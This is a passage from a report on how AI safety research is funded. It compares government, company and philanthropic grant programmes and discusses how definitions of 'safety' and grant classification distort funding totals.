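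The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads, is narrower still. According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, it funds research on reducing the risks from misaligned AI systems. Researchers can work on preventing a system from doing harm even if it tries to, or on building systems that don't try. The fund began with £15 million and has grown to over £27 million. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports that £5.6 million of this came from OpenAI and that the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. AISI also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences among the backers.

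The Alignment Project shows that AI companies sometimes fund outside alignment research, but the sums are modest. Coefficient's grant to Resolution is several times the size of the project's whole fund. Resolution is led by Geoffrey Irving, who was UK AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. UK AISI says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

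The institute has a separate Challenge Fund, which gives projects between £50,000 and £200,000. UK AISI names cyberattacks and AI misuse among the fund's subjects. OpenAI has instead put the two concerns into one programme, a six-month Safety Fellowship that began in September 2026 and pays outside researchers to work on robustness, privacy, agent oversight or misuse prevention (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, 2026).

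### Money for content harms under other names

Donors also support work on AI's everyday harms without calling it AI safety research. In November 2026, OpenAI pledged $2 million to a scientific network on children's rights and protection. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* says the money will help researchers develop tools to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children. In January 2026, OpenAI's *EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant* announced €500,000 for research and for organizations working with young people in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The company files both announcements under "Global Affairs".

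These two commitments total less than $3 million, about 1% of what Manifund expects the separate OpenAI Foundation to give to AI safety in 2026. They are probably a tiny part of what OpenAI spends on protecting young users, because the company uses its ordinary budget to pay the people who build and run its own safeguards.

A much larger sum comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*, the coalition plans to invest more than $500 million over five years in the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. If it spreads the money evenly, that is at least $100 million a year, as much as Astralis hopes to give in 2026. Only some of this will concern harmful content, but much of it addresses the social effects that AI ethics researchers study. Manifund's bulletin is a guide to AI safety funders, so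 it doesn't profile the coalition. Because the bulletin leaves out much of the money for present harms, it isn't evidence that donors neglect them.

Searching for the word "safety" would also miss a lot of money. Schmidt Sciences has renamed its "AI Safety Science" programme the "Science of Trustworthy AI". Coefficient's main AI fund is "Navigating Transformative AI". AI Forge, a joint programme of two American government agencies, pays for research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, with awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work. Manifund includes all three programmes in its bulletin, although none has "safety" in its current name.

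A funder's new name doesn't necessarily mean that anybody lost a grant, but the change in Britain at least affected the examples that applicants saw. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), written for applicants to a British grant programme, used AI-generated misinformation as an example of a safety problem. The Challenge Fund, which the institute announced under its new name, puts more emphasis on attacks and misuse. Because these are different programmes, the contrast is evidence that the institute now encourages different proposals, not that it cancelled existing work. The agreement in which America's NIST dropped "AI safety" from the skills it wanted is also evidence of changed priorities rather than cancelled grants, because it covered research partnerships.

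### Spending and choices that leave no public record

AI companies don't publish what they spend on each kind of safety work, and the amounts could be large compared with many grants. Arb Research estimated that more than 100 people work full time on safeguards such as classifiers. If each costs an employer $400,000 a year (an invented figure), the total is more than $40 million. That is close to the full first round of Lightcone Commons, and it doesn't include the cost of running classifiers on customers' conversations. Companies also spend unknown amounts on alignment, so a comparison based on grants could be wrong in either direction.

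Large grants to organizations are also difficult to divide by subject. Redwood Research works mainly on controlling misaligned AI, but it also published Greenblatt's plan for catching would-be bioterrorists. FAR.AI has studied weaknesses that could matter for both jailbreaks and alignment. If an organization can spend a grant on whatever it considers most useful, the funder may not know in advance how much will go to misuse research. Classifying each grant by its recipient's best-known subject might therefore produce quite inaccurate totals.

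The number of grants can also give a different impression from the amount of money. By 1 November, BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million in total, or about $7,200 each. Coefficient's single grant to Resolution was worth more than 17 times that total. BlueDot's list is more useful for learning what newcomers work on, and the Resolution grant for learning where large donors think money will help most.

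Grant records can't show what a funder would have supported under a different definition of AI safety. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and filters out 200 because they concern everyday content harms. If the staff would have rejected all 200 anyway, the filter only saved them time. If they would have preferred ten of the 200 to proposals that won, the narrow definition changed who received ten grants. The published list of winners would be the same in both cases.

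Even without such a rule, many good proposals go unfunded. Grantmaking.ai, a small programme housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for a $1 million round in 2026. It screened out 143, and reviewers endorsed 91, but it funded only 33. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore received no money. Widening the definition of AI safety would have added competitors for the same $1 million.

A funder could measure the effect of its definition by having staff score a random sample of the excluded proposals together with the eligible ones. The scores would still depend on how staff weigh everyday harms against catastrophes, but they would show whether the definition was excluding work that the funder would have chosen.
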